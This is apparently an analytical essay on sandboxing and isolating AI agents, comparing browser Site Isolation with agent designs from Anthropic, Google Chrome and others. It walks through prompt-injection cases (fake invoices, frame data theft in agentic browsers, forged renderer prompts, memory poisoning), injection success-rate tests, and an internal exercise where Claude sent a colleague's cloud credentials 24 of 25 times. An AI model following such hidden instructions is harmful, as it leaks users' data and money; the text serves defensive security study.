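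By default, Application Guard still did not let employees print from the virtual machine or copy and paste between it and the rest of the computer, and they lost their cookies and favourites when a session ended. According to Microsoft's list of settings, they also could not save downloads to the main system, use the camera or microphone, or use the graphics card to speed up video unless an administrator allowed it.

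Administrators could restore these functions only by letting data cross the virtual machine's boundary. Microsoft's *Application Guard settings* explains that even printing sends data from an untrusted site out of the virtual machine, through the operating system and on to the printer. Microsoft also warned that an attacker who had taken over a virtual machine with camera and microphone access could use both without the employee's knowledge. It advised against letting employees copy material from Edge into the virtual machine. Microsoft left each company to find the "proper balance between isolation-based security and productivity".

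Microsoft announced the end of Application Guard in December 2023 and dropped it from the version of Windows 11 released in October 2024. Wagensonner, a Microsoft employee, says in *Deprecation of Microsoft Defender Application Guard* (2025) that the company wanted to "streamline our security offerings" and concentrate on more advanced protection. Neowin's *Microsoft Windows 11 24H2 ditches Defender Application Guard and browser extensions* (2024) quotes a statement in which Microsoft also argued that Edge was already very secure without Application Guard. Microsoft didn't mention lost functions in either explanation. A commenter on Wagensonner's post doubted that Microsoft would ever give the real reason.

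Microsoft (2026) planned to remove the remaining support from Edge in late September 2026 and expected this to affect relatively few computers. That forecast is weak evidence of how popular the feature had been, because current versions of Windows no longer included it. Low use would not prove that employees disliked it either, because it had always been off unless an administrator enabled it.

Microsoft offers other Edge features in place of Application Guard, including SmartScreen, which warns people about dangerous sites and downloads. SmartScreen doesn't restrict copying or printing, but Wagensonner concedes that it doesn't stop attacks through unknown flaws the way a virtual machine can, and that none of the alternatives fully replaces Application Guard.

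## Why agents need what isolation withholds

Companies that used Application Guard could restore printing or copying only by letting data cross the virtual machine's boundary. Pessimists about agents expect the same bind to come up constantly, because much of what people want from an agent is that it carries data across boundaries for them. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Many of the tasks people want to delegate take data from some compartments and act in others.
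2. Isolation protects people by blocking flows between compartments.
3. A boundary cannot reliably tell the flows a task needs from the flows an attacker wants.
4. Therefore, a boundary strict enough to protect the user also stops many of these tasks.

Researchers could test premise 1, the empirical one, by counting what people ask agents to do. Premise 2 is close to a definition. The conclusion also depends on premise 3, which is easy to leave out, because a boundary that could pick out the needed flows would protect the user and still let the task go ahead. Premise 3 is a claim about what engineers can build, and most of the disagreement between optimists and pessimists is about whether it is true.

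The argument was never a problem for Site Isolation because premise 1 is mostly false for websites. When data had to move from one site to another, a person usually moved it.

People who design defences for agents tend to assume premise 1 without testing it. In *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) describe a personal agent that may read its user's card numbers, contact details and travel preferences, and may send emails, make payments and change the calendar. They add that such tasks often require the agent to disclose some of this information to outsiders. This description of an assistant is plausible, but they give no figures on how many real requests fit it.

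### Moving a flight

Suppose the organiser of a meeting moves it from Thursday to Friday, and the user asks her agent to change her flight. The new meeting time is in her calendar, and the booking reference is in an old email from the airline. The agent has to change the booking in her airline account, have her card charged for the difference in fare and enter the new flight in her calendar. Between these four compartments there are 4 × 3 = 12 possible flows, and the task needs four of them:

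| From | To mail | To calendar | To airline | To card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail | – | not needed | booking reference | not needed |
| Calendar | not needed | – | new meeting time | not needed |
| Airline | not needed | new flight times | – | amount due |
| Card | not needed | not needed | not needed | – |

The example assumes that a payment service holds the card and pays the airline, so the agent only has to pass on the amount due. If the agent typed the card number into the airline's form instead, data worth stealing would flow from the card to the airline. As with Split GPG, people can sometimes make a task safer by rearranging it to use a different flow.

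Full isolation permits none of the twelve flows, so the task fails. The agent could still look up the new meeting time or list Friday's flights, but it would help the user very little, because she would have to carry all four pieces of information herself, as she would with four browser tabs.

Without isolation, the agent can complete the task but has eight flows it doesn't need. Five of them lead into or out of the mail account, which is especially exposed because strangers can write to it and the agent can write from it to anyone. A flow from mail to the card could lead the agent to pay a fake invoice, and a flow the other way could send the user's card statement to a stranger.

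Even an ideal boundary that permitted only the four needed flows would let data travel between other pairs in stages. Mail cannot send anything to the card directly, but it can send something to the airline, which can send something to the card. If we count such indirect routes, the four permitted flows connect seven of the twelve pairs. The three extra routes run from mail to the calendar, from mail to the card and from the calendar to the card. How much this matters depends on what the mediator lets through. A mediator that accepts only a short booking reference leaves little room for an attack, while one that passes on free text leaves plenty.

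An attacker may also use a flow that the task needs. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a user asks for a five-day trip to Paris, and the agent queries a flight search tool that an attacker has compromised. The tool's answer includes an instruction to authorise a $500 payment to the attacker's account. In the flight example, the same kind of attack would come through the flow from the airline to the card. Blocking that flow would protect the money, but it would also prevent the agent from paying for any change to the booking.

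Premise 3 therefore looks right for a boundary that checks only which two compartments a flow connects. A boundary that also checked the amount and the recipient might stop the false payment and allow the real one. Zhang and colleagues are optimistic about this, and propose giving a temporary agent only the data its task requires and checking every message it sends or receives.

### Three designs from one company

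In May 2026 Anthropic described how it isolates three products built on its Claude models. They make a useful comparison because the same company gave its agents very different amounts of access:

| | Code execution in claude.ai | Claude Code with its sandbox | Claude Cowork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where code runs | A temporary container on Anthropic's servers | The developer's computer | A virtual machine on the user's computer |
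| What the code can reach | Files belonging to the current session | Files on the computer, but no network by default | A folder the user has chosen, and Claude's settings folder |
| What the agent can do with it | Run code and produce files | Run commands and change files in the workspace | Run code and work on the files in the folder |
| Resource cost | Starting a container | Very little delay | Starting a whole virtual machine |
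| Function cost | No lasting workspace and no access to the user's own files | The user must judge commands that need more access | Files outside the folder stay out of reach |

Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, uses *the temporary container*. Anthropic says that the possible damage there is minimal, but so is what the agent can do. Before launch, Anthropic's engineers worked mostly on traditional security problems, such as protecting the company's servers and isolating customers from one another. Isolating customers removes no function, because no customer's task needs another customer's files. In that respect the container resembles Site Isolation. Users do lose function because the container also separates the agent from their own files.

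Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a sandbox on the developer's machine. Anthropic thinks coding agents are of limited use without access to the developer's files, shell and network, so it had to find a way to allow some access to each. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains why the sandbox has to restrict both files and network connections. With unrestricted network access, an agent could send out secret keys it finds on the disk. If it could change any file, it could easily break out of the sandbox and gain network access. Traffic leaves the sandbox only through a proxy, a separate program outside it that checks which domain the agent is trying to contact and asks the user about new ones.

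A version of Claude Code that runs on Anthropic's servers shows how narrow a permitted flow can be. Programmers commonly store and share code with git, a tool that needs a credential to upload changes. Anthropic keeps the real credential outside the sandbox and gives the agent a limited substitute. When the agent uploads code, a proxy checks, for example, that the upload goes only to the branch set up for the task. The proxy then attaches the real credential and forwards the request.

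Claude Code's local sandbox also has gaps. According to Anthropic's documentation, it covers shell commands, but the agent's built-in file tools and MCP servers run directly on the user's computer. An MCP server is a small program that connects an agent to tools or data using the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. To confine the file tools and MCP servers as well, developers have to run all of Claude Code inside an isolation boundary.

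Claude Cowork, which does general office work, uses a virtual machine with access to a folder the user chooses. Claude Code can ask a developer whether a shell command is safe, but Anthropic decided that it couldn't expect an office worker to know, so it wanted a boundary that holds without asking the user. The user also chooses whether the agent may only read the folder's files, may change them, or may change but not delete them. The user's credentials stay in the computer's password store, outside the virtual machine.

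The virtual machine also limits what employers can monitor. Many companies run software that checks their computers for signs of an attack, but the isolation that contains the agent also prevents this software from monitoring activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

### What Cowork moved out of its virtual machine

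At first, everything in Cowork ran inside the virtual machine, including the agent loop, the program that sends the context to the model and carries out the tool calls the model chooses. If the virtual machine failed to start, the whole product stopped working. Anthropic, which develops Cowork, moved the loop out and left code execution inside, so that the agent can still answer the user and help find the fault when the virtual machine fails. Anthropic says this had minimal effect on security, because the virtual machine still controls which files and network addresses the code can reach.

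Anthropic also moved the MCP servers that run on the user's computer out of the virtual machine. They had been harder to audit there, and updates to the virtual machine could break them. Some also had to work with other programs on the computer, such as databases, which they couldn't do from inside. Anthropic now treats these servers like any other software a user might install, and lets a company's administrators decide which to allow.

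Only part of this evidence supports the pessimists. Anthropic moved the agent loop because the virtual machine was unreliable, and better engineering might have fixed that, as well as the servers that broke after an update. But a server built to query a local database has to reach that database, and the boundary blocked it. Making the system faster or more reliable would not have helped, so Anthropic had to open the boundary, run the server outside it or give up the function.

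The flight shows the limits of all three designs more clearly. The sandboxed code normally has no access to the user's mail, calendar or airline account. For the agent to move the flight, she would have to add connectors, which link it to outside services, or give it similar access to her accounts. Anthropic says that Cowork can reach only the chosen folder "until the user adds connectors". The firm boundary in these products is around code and files, and a task that joins several accounts mostly bypasses it. This suggests that Anthropic has so far kept such tasks possible by leaving an opening for them, as one would expect if premises 1 and 2 were true. It doesn't prove that connectors are unsafe.

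### Tasks that stay in one compartment

The argument doesn't count against isolation when a task needs only one compartment, and a lot of useful work is like that. An agent fixing a bug may need to read the code, change it and run the tests, all within one repository (the folder that holds a project's code and its history). An agent summarizing public web pages must visit many sites, but none of them holds the user's private data, and the result goes only to the user. In both cases a boundary can permit every flow the task needs and still block those that would do the most harm.

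Isolation can also add functionality. Sandboxing cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%, so the agent can work longer without waiting for an answer. Similarly, Chrome restored SharedArrayBuffer once Site Isolation made it safe.

The 84% reduction in prompts, which Anthropic measured in its internal use, is good evidence that isolation can replace a more annoying safeguard. But Anthropic doesn't say how many users it measured or over what period, and the users presumably worked for Anthropic. The figure also counts prompts rather than finished tasks, so it doesn't show how often the sandbox blocked something a developer wanted. A developer who had already switched off all approvals would see no reduction in prompts, and would notice the sandbox mainly when it blocked a connection.

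Coding is also less self-contained than the example of the bug suggests. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined why Claude Code stops work of its own accord, using a sample of 500,000 completed turns (a turn is the work between one user message and the next). In 12% of these stops, the agent asked for missing credentials, tokens or access. This is a share of stops, not tasks, and a Claude model classified them, so we can't conclude that 12% of coding tasks cross a boundary. Still, coding agents fairly often need authority they don't have.

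The objection therefore narrows the argument but does not defeat it. Premise 1 is that *many* tasks join compartments, and how much that matters depends on how common these tasks are compared with tasks that don't.

### How real use divides

There is no known count of how many compartments agents' tasks need. One reason, according to Anthropic, is that it can see individual tool calls made through its public API, the service that other companies' programs use to access its models, but can't reliably piece them together into tasks. If an agent reads a calendar and then changes a booking, Anthropic may see two separate actions. It can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, and has analysed about 400,000 of them from October 2025 to April 2026, but people use Claude Code overwhelmingly for programming.

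The closest substitute is the share of agent use devoted to software work. In Anthropic's sample of about a million tool calls from its public API, nearly 50% were for software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. Stein (2026) examined 177,436 publicly available MCP tools in *How are AI agents used?* and found that 67% were for software and other IT work. Servers mainly offering such tools received 90% of downloads.

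Both sources probably overstate software's share of tasks. A programming job can involve a long series of file edits, each counted as a tool call, while a restaurant booking may take only a few calls. Stein's downloads record when someone installs a server, not what an agent does with it, and he warns that they may mostly show what developers are trying out. For comparison, he cites data on Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in agent. Only about 30% of requests to Comet's agent came from people in computer and mathematical occupations, and some of those requests were presumably about shopping or travel.

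Some software tasks span several compartments and some other tasks stay in one, so software's share isn't the same as the share of tasks that stay in one compartment. An agent that repairs a live web service may need the code, a customer database and the company's server accounts, while an agent that tidies up one spreadsheet needs only the spreadsheet.

Several trends suggest that agents are getting the means to do more tasks that join compartments:

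- Stein found that the share of downloads going to tools that change something, such as editing a file or sending an email, rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026.
- General-purpose tools, such as those that control a whole browser, rose from 41% to 50% of downloads over the same period.
- The number of public MCP servers able to make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

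A tool that controls a browser could carry data among all the sites where its user is logged in. Someone could also use it only to test a single web page, and the download figures would look the same in either case.

OpenAI's data on Codex, its coding and work agent, support the same conclusion but have a similar weakness. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that use was growing faster among non-developers than among developers, although software still made up the largest part of it. The share of weekly users who invoked at least one "skill", a reusable set of instructions, rose from 5.4% on 1 March to 26.6% on 11 June 2026. Some skills come in plugins that connect Codex to other services, such as Google Drive, but others only help with a file format like PDF, so the rise doesn't show how many tasks joined two services.

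There is less evidence for errands like the flight. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed people about which tasks they would hand to an AI agent. It had to base its scenarios for booking travel and scheduling appointments on demonstrations of agents, because such actions were "not yet reflected in conversational usage data". However, records of chatbot conversations are a poor place to look for these actions. Johnston and colleagues cite an earlier study of a browser agent that people did use for shopping and travel, as well as for work and learning.

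Any such record is also biased in the optimists' favour, because people can delegate only what their agent's access allows. If an agent can't reach the airline account, its user may change the flight herself and never ask, so the task that isolation prevented doesn't appear in the data. Qubes OS's survey probably missed people for a similar reason. One way to estimate the missing tasks is to look at a place with few obstacles. Johnston and colleagues found that OpenAI's own staff used Codex for recruiting, sales, planning and communication as well as programming. But OpenAI's staff also have training, unlimited use and an employer that encourages them, so wider access alone doesn't explain their wider use.

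Premise 1 is probably true of a growing minority of what agents do today. Most recorded use is software work, and a good part of that can stay within one repository if a few narrow flows are open. The premise could be true of a much larger share of the work people would delegate to agents, but nobody has measured that.

### How much access people grant

There is somewhat better evidence on how closely people supervise agents than on what they let agents access. Anthropic found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so many of them seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. These figures don't show which accounts or folders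 the agents could use, and that can't be inferred from the level of supervision, since someone who approves every action may still let the agent read all her mail.

Anthropic also used Claude to judge the tool calls on its public API. About 80% seemed to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible. However, "restricted permissions" could describe an agent limited to a single folder or one with access to everything except a single system.

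Anthropic says that in 2025 it would have rejected giving Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services. By May 2026 that level of access was routine at Anthropic, and the company said it made its developers more productive.

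## What happens when one model reads across the boundary

An agent's broad access is dangerous partly because the agent has to interpret the data it handles, whereas Chrome's browser process passes data along without interpreting it. To move the flight in the earlier example, the agent has to find the booking reference in an email. The model that reads the email also chooses the next action, so an instruction that a stranger has hidden in the email can change what the agent does.

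### The confused deputy

Security engineers knew a simpler form of this problem decades before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its customers could run a compiler, which translates source code into a form the computer can run, and name a file for the debugging output. Tymshare let the compiler save statistics in the compiler's own directory, which also held the company's billing records. One customer named the billing file for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the records.

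The customer had no right to change the billing file, but the compiler did. Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from both Tymshare and the customer, and couldn't tell the operating system which it was using. Tymshare first added a way to switch between the two, but some programs needed more than two sources of authority. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which both identify a resource and grant permission to use it. With capabilities, the customer would have had to give the compiler one for the output file, and wouldn't have had one that allowed writing to the billing file.

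Capabilities would help less with an agent. The compiler's code specified which output belonged in which file, and only lacked a way to pass this to the operating system. An agent's code leaves such decisions to the model, which makes them from its context, and an attacker may have written part of that context. The agent that moves the flight needs permission to have the card charged. If a hidden instruction gets it to pay a fake invoice, it is using a capability its user gave it, so a capability check would let the payment through. Capabilities would still protect any account the user never connected.

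Some agentic browsers also have the older kind of confusion, which engineers can fix. *Site Isolation is Dead* (Lee, Keum and colleagues, 2026) examined two open-source agentic browsers and seven browser extensions with agents. These products generally run the agent separately from the renderer processes that display web pages, and the two exchange messages. Like Site Isolation's designers, Lee and colleagues assumed that an attacker had already taken over the renderer for one page. The attacker could then send the agent a forged message containing a prompt, and the agent would carry it out as if the user had typed it. All nine products were vulnerable. In one demonstration, the attacker obtained a paper the victim had submitted to a conference and sent phishing emails in the victim's name.

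The fix is to check which process a prompt came from, much as Chrome checks which site a renderer belongs to before giving it cookies. The check works whatever the forged prompt contains, but it can't help when the user asks the agent to read a page that contains a hostile instruction.

### Why SQL injection had a cleaner fix

Many websites keep their data in databases and query them in the language SQL. Careless programmers build each query by joining the website's own text to whatever a visitor typed. A visitor can type something that the database reads as a new command, and may be able to copy or change the whole database. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the visitor's values, so the database never treats a value as a command, whatever characters it contains.

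In December 2025 David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that prompt injection may never have a fix equivalent to the one for SQL injection. A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. In his example, a recruiter asks a model to score CVs, and one applicant hides text in his CV telling the model to approve it.

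Developers can mark the CV as data, or train the model to give priority to the recruiter's instructions. David C thinks such measures make attacks harder but add a distinction that the model itself doesn't enforce. He therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and advises developers to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks. He writes that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

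This argument applies to current models, and David C says only that there is "a good chance" prompt injection will never have a proper fix. A future design might separate instructions from data more firmly. Even then, an agent's user may well want it to follow instructions in a document, whereas a website's database should never treat a visitor's surname as a command. Someone who asks an agent to install a program expects it to follow the installation guide, and someone who asks it to deal with the requests in a colleague's email expects it to act on them. A rule that data may never contain instructions would block both tasks.

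David C recommends safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do. He likes a simple rule, from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. An attacker would then gain nothing by confusing the model. But anyone can write to the user's inbox, so once the agent had read the email with the booking reference, it would have only a stranger's privileges and could no longer change the flight.

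### The Washington tests of agentic browsers

Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested how much of the same-origin policy still applies when a browser has an agent. In late January and early February 2026, they tried seven products in eight configurations, testing OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas both with and without its Agent Mode. They built test pages on separate domains containing facts such as which animals a fictional Alice likes. They then asked each agent questions it could answer only by reading certain parts of those pages. They also asked the agents to enter text, first by requesting it directly and then by telling them to follow a page's instructions.

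| Configuration | Reads embedded frames from other origins | Reads tabs from other origins | Types at the user's request | Types what the page instructs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo AI | No | With permission | No | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas | No | Through chat memory | With permission | With permission |
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes, in Auto Browse mode | No |
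| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |

The four configurations that read embedded frames from other origins could also type into pages, which makes data theft possible. Suppose a news page shows an advertisement in a frame, and the user asks the agent to summarise the page. The same-origin policy stops the advertisement's code from reading the page around it, but the agent reads both. If the agent follows an instruction hidden in the advertisement, it can copy the surrounding text into a form that sends it to the attacker, who doesn't need a bug in the browser.

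Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated this kind of theft on ChatGPT Atlas in Agent Mode, in both directions between a page and a frame inside it. They worry more about a frame stealing from the surrounding page, since sites with private data often don't let other sites frame them or don't show that data inside a frame. They also found the preconditions for theft in Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet. Those three products refused the simple injected instructions, but Roesner and Kohlbrenner hadn't tried to write sophisticated ones.

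They conclude that in such products the same-origin policy is only as strong as the agent's defences against prompt injection. This follows from the design even for the three products they didn't break, because when an agent can read one origin and write to another, only the model's behaviour prevents it from transferring data between them.

Edge with Copilot freely read tabs from other origins but couldn't act on pages. Its answers went only to the user, as find-in-page results do, so it was harder for an attacker to get the data out. Being unable to act on pages also meant it couldn't fill in forms for the user.

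The tests don't always show everything the agents could do. If an agent ignored a frame, its developers might have withheld the frame's contents from the model or trained the model not to use them. Firefox was the clearest case. It shows users the prompt it builds, which contains only the outer page's text, so an injection can't make the model reveal what is in the frame. Atlas without Agent Mode was less clear, because it sometimes included framed text in early experiments but not in later ones.

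Roesner and Kohlbrenner also describe an attack in which a page gets the agent to submit a form on another site. Claude for Chrome would be especially dangerous here because it can run its own JavaScript in any page or frame. The researchers demonstrated this ability, but they did not trigger it with a working injection.

Another of their attacks needs no injection. Several products save what the agent learned from one page and use it to answer questions about another. When Roesner and Kohlbrenner asked Comet which animals Alice liked, it combined answers from pages they had visited earlier. A fake bank page could leave a false telephone number in this memory, and the agent might later give it to a user who asks how to reach the bank. A model that never obeyed a hidden instruction could still make this mistake, because it can no longer tell where a fact came from.

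Brave, Google and Microsoft acknowledged the findings. OpenAI declined the report because it lacked an end-to-end prompt injection, and the other three companies hadn't replied when the paper appeared. OpenAI's response raises the question of whether missing isolation is a flaw in itself or becomes one only when someone has a working injection. Browser makers treated missing isolation between websites as a flaw in itself when they built Site Isolation, which protects users even from renderer bugs that nobody has found yet.

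### One context for every tool call

Agents outside the browser mix data in the same way. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examines OpenClaw and three similar agents. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and connect to their files, mail and other accounts. An ordinary operating system gives each running program its own memory, and when a user chains programs together, each receives only what the previous one passes on. The four agents instead put the result of every tool call into one shared context, so hostile text in the first result can influence every later call.

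Pirch and colleagues found no deliberate isolation between successive tool calls in any of the four, even NemoClaw, Nvidia's version, which runs the whole agent in a sandbox and filters its network traffic. The sandbox limits what a misled agent can reach, but it doesn't stop one tool's output from misleading the agent about the next step. Agents sometimes summarise a long context to save space. Summarising may happen to remove the hostile text, but it may also copy that text into the agent's long-term memory.

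Pirch and colleagues propose giving each tool call a scoped context, with only the data the call needs and explicit channels for its input and output. In one of their examples, a user asks for next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet. At present, the model's context contains the weather service's whole reply when it writes the spreadsheet. With scoped contexts, the spreadsheet step could receive only seven dates and seven temperatures, so an instruction hidden in the reply would never reach it.

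They argue that this is feasible but don't report building it. As with the flight, short values such as a booking reference are safer to pass on than free text. Pirch and colleagues suggest summarising or cleaning outputs before passing them on, but a model that writes the summary has to read any hostile text in them, so some later designs use separate models for untrusted text. Someone also has to decide what each step needs, which is easy for the weather but harder when the agent learns what to do next from the document it is reading.

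### How well models resist

Pirch and colleagues treat the model as completely untrusted, because they think making it resistant to manipulation is infeasible for the foreseeable future. Developers can reply that models have become much harder to manipulate. Most of the best published figures come from tests by Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI models to find their weaknesses:

| Model | Gray Swan test | Success on one attempt | Success with repeated attempts |
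|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | "Very strong" attacks | 4.7% | 63% after 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Agent Red Teaming | About 0.1% | 5–6% after 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Indirect Prompt Injection | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Indirect Prompt Injection | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect Prompt Injection | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 |

The first row comes from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the second from Anthropic's account of how it contains its agents, and the rest from the system card (a report on a model's tests) that Anthropic published with Opus 5 in July 2026. Only the last three rows are directly comparable. Anthropic has stopped reporting the Agent Red Teaming test because its models did too well for the results to distinguish between them. The newer test uses 1,130 attacks that had worked across several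 models and were designed to make an agent do irreversible harm, such as leaking private data or sending money.

Anthropic tested its own model, Opus 5, as a browser agent in 129 scenarios, with ten attacks on each. Without additional safeguards, 3.70% of the attempts succeeded, compared with 31.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic then added a filter that inspects what the agent reads and another that blocks dangerous actions, and no attack succeeded. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* has an optimistic title but notes that OpenAI said in December that the problem may never be fully solved. OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 Sol are less impressive. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that about 0.05% of attacks typed directly by a user succeeded, compared with 3.77% of those hidden in material the agent reads.

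This is rapid progress, but the rates depend heavily on what the agent is doing, so a company can't take a good result in one setting as evidence that its agent is safe in another. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that every attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a coding test, but that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface. Against Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards, 0.45% of coding attacks succeeded, compared with 29.7% of browser attacks.

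It also matters whether a test measures the model alone. Anthropic's September 2026 injection tests of Claude Fable 5.1 include a filter that can redirect a request to the older Opus 4.8. The result describes the product people use, which is what they need to know, but it is weaker evidence of how hard Fable 5.1 itself is to confuse.

### When a low rate is enough

An attacker can usually try more than once. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be:

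1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.1% and n = 100, the formula gives about 9.5%. The measured figure for Opus 4.7 was 5–6%, so the formula overestimates the risk here, probably because some tasks are much harder to attack than others. In Anthropic's coding tests of Opus 5 without safeguards, only 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but with 200 attempts on each of 40 scenarios, the attacker succeeded at least once in 13 of them. With the filter on incoming text, that fell to four.

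An average success rate can also be low even when a few attacks are very effective. A rate of 0.2% across 1,130 attacks could mean that each works about once in 500 attempts, or that two work nearly every time and the rest never do. An attacker who found one of those two could put it on a public web page and use it against every agent that reads the page with the same model.

The perfect browser score also leaves some room for failure. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real situations, a true failure rate of 2.3% would still produce no failures about one time in twenty. They aren't a random sample, so the real rate could be higher or lower. Anthropic chose strong attacks and let the attacker try repeatedly, while real attackers often don't know how their target has set up its agent and risk detection each time they try. But real attackers can also invent attacks that no test includes.

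A boundary outside the model limits what an agent can do, whatever text it reads. If the agent has no connection to the bank, no email can make it transfer money. Boundaries can fail too, as Chrome's bugs show, but once Google fixes a bug, the attack that relied on it stops working. Retraining a model, by contrast, only makes attacks less likely to succeed, and nobody can list the texts that still work.

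Whether a low attack success rate is enough depends on how often the agent meets attacks and what a successful one can do, so the same model could be safe enough for one job and not for another. As an invented example, suppose a user's agent reads 50 hostile pages a year, and each has a 0.2% chance of success. The user can expect one successful attack every ten years. That is probably acceptable if the worst outcome is a bad restaurant recommendation, but not if the agent can empty the user's savings account. A company with 10,000 such users should expect about 1,000 successful attacks a year, so it might reasonably want a firm boundary even if a single user wouldn't.

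Resistance to hidden instructions also offers little protection when the hostile instruction comes from the user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic emailed a colleague a prompt and asked for help running it. The prompt looked like an ordinary task, but one step told Claude to read the colleague's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The colleague pasted it into Claude Code. Anthropic repeated the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials 24 times. Claude had no reason to treat the instruction as a stranger's, since it came from the user, whose instructions it is supposed to follow. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the files the agent could read and the addresses it could contact would have stopped the theft.

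## Deciding for each task what an agent may reach

Chrome can assign a document to a compartment as soon as it has the document's address, and the assignment is the same for every user and purpose. The right boundary for an agent depends on what the user asks it to do, so someone or something has to draw a new one for each task. The agent in the earlier example needs the user's mail and airline account to move her flight, but not to find her a restaurant.

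Requests rarely list everything the agent will need. Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents*, which explains how Chrome's engineers test their agent, gives the example of a user who asks for help downloading a podcast episode from "my youtube account". The user gives no address, so the model has to infer it. That is easy for YouTube, but harder when a user asks to move a flight to fit a new meeting time, because the request doesn't mention the airline or the email account that has the booking reference.

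### Chrome's Agent Origin Sets

On 28 January 2026, Google launched auto browse, a feature that lets Chrome's agent open websites and click on the user's behalf, according to Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026). Parker had described Agent Origin Sets, the boundary planned for the agent, the month before.

The model that plans the agent's steps reads web pages, which can mislead it, so it can propose an origin but can't add one. A separate gating function, which isn't exposed to untrusted web content, checks whether the proposed origin is relevant to the user's task. If it is, Chrome adds the origin to the session's read-only or read-writable set. The agent can read content from origins in either set, but it can click and type only on those in the read-writable set.

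Chrome can then withhold everything else from the model. If a shop's page contains an advertisement from an unlisted origin, the user sees the advertisement but the model doesn't, so the model can't follow an instruction hidden there. The planner may also use pages that the user has explicitly shared with it, but it can't use them to add new origins by itself.

When the planner wants to open an origin the agent isn't yet allowed to read, a model checks whether the origin is relevant before Chrome starts loading the page. The same check applies when a page tries to send the agent somewhere new. An attacker can also steal data by getting the agent to open an address that contains the user's card number, so Chrome has a fixed rule that restricts addresses written by the model to known, public ones.

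The model that checks navigation is a variant of Google's User Alignment Critic. Parker traces the idea for the critic partly to CaMeL, a research system from Google DeepMind. The critic also checks each action the planner proposes and can veto any that don't serve the user's goal. It receives only a description of the action, not the page's unfiltered content.

Chrome can exclude an origin that isn't on the list as firmly as it enforces Site Isolation. But the list itself depends on a judgement about which origins are relevant, and a model makes that judgement, at least for navigation.

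Shielding the gating function from web content makes it harder to attack, but also gives it less information to decide with. Suppose the calendar entry for the meeting tells everyone to rebook through the company's travel site. The planner reads this and proposes the site. If the gating function receives only the user's request and the site's address, it lacks the explanation for why the site is needed. An attacker's fake travel site could look equally relevant. Depending on how strict it is, the gate would block some sites that tasks need or admit some that attackers want the agent to reach. Parker gives no figures for either kind of mistake.

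Besides using the sets, Chrome asks the user before the agent visits certain sensitive sites, such as banks, and before it signs in with a stored password. The agent is also meant to stop before it pays for something or sends a message.

The first release was simpler than the full design and tracked only the read-writable set. This may explain why the Washington researchers, who tested Chrome's agent around the time of the launch, found that it could read embedded frames from other origins. In August 2026 Google Cloud described the agent as limited to origins "strictly relevant to the immediate task". Cyber Security 360's *Con l’architettura agentica di Chrome Enterprise il browser è un'altra cosa* reports that this description, written for business customers, comes from the December design. That doesn't show whether Chrome now tracks the two sets separately.

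### The flight with origin sets

The flight example shows how much each version of the boundary would help. The agent needs to read from mail, the calendar and the airline, and to write to the calendar, the airline and the card's payment service. That makes nine pairs of source and target. Two of them, calendar to calendar and airline to airline, cross no boundary. That leaves seven flows, of which the task needs four.

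Chrome's published design is a little looser, because the agent may read any origin it may write to. The payment service therefore also becomes a source, which adds two flows. With a single set of origins for both reading and writing, all four can exchange data freely. The table's first row is a baseline in which the user is logged in to 20 accounts and the agent has no boundary.

| Boundary | Flows permitted | Flows the task doesn't need |
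|---|---|---|
| None, with 20 accounts | 380 | 376 |
| One set of four origins | 12 | 8 |
| Read-only and read-writable sets | 9 | 5 |
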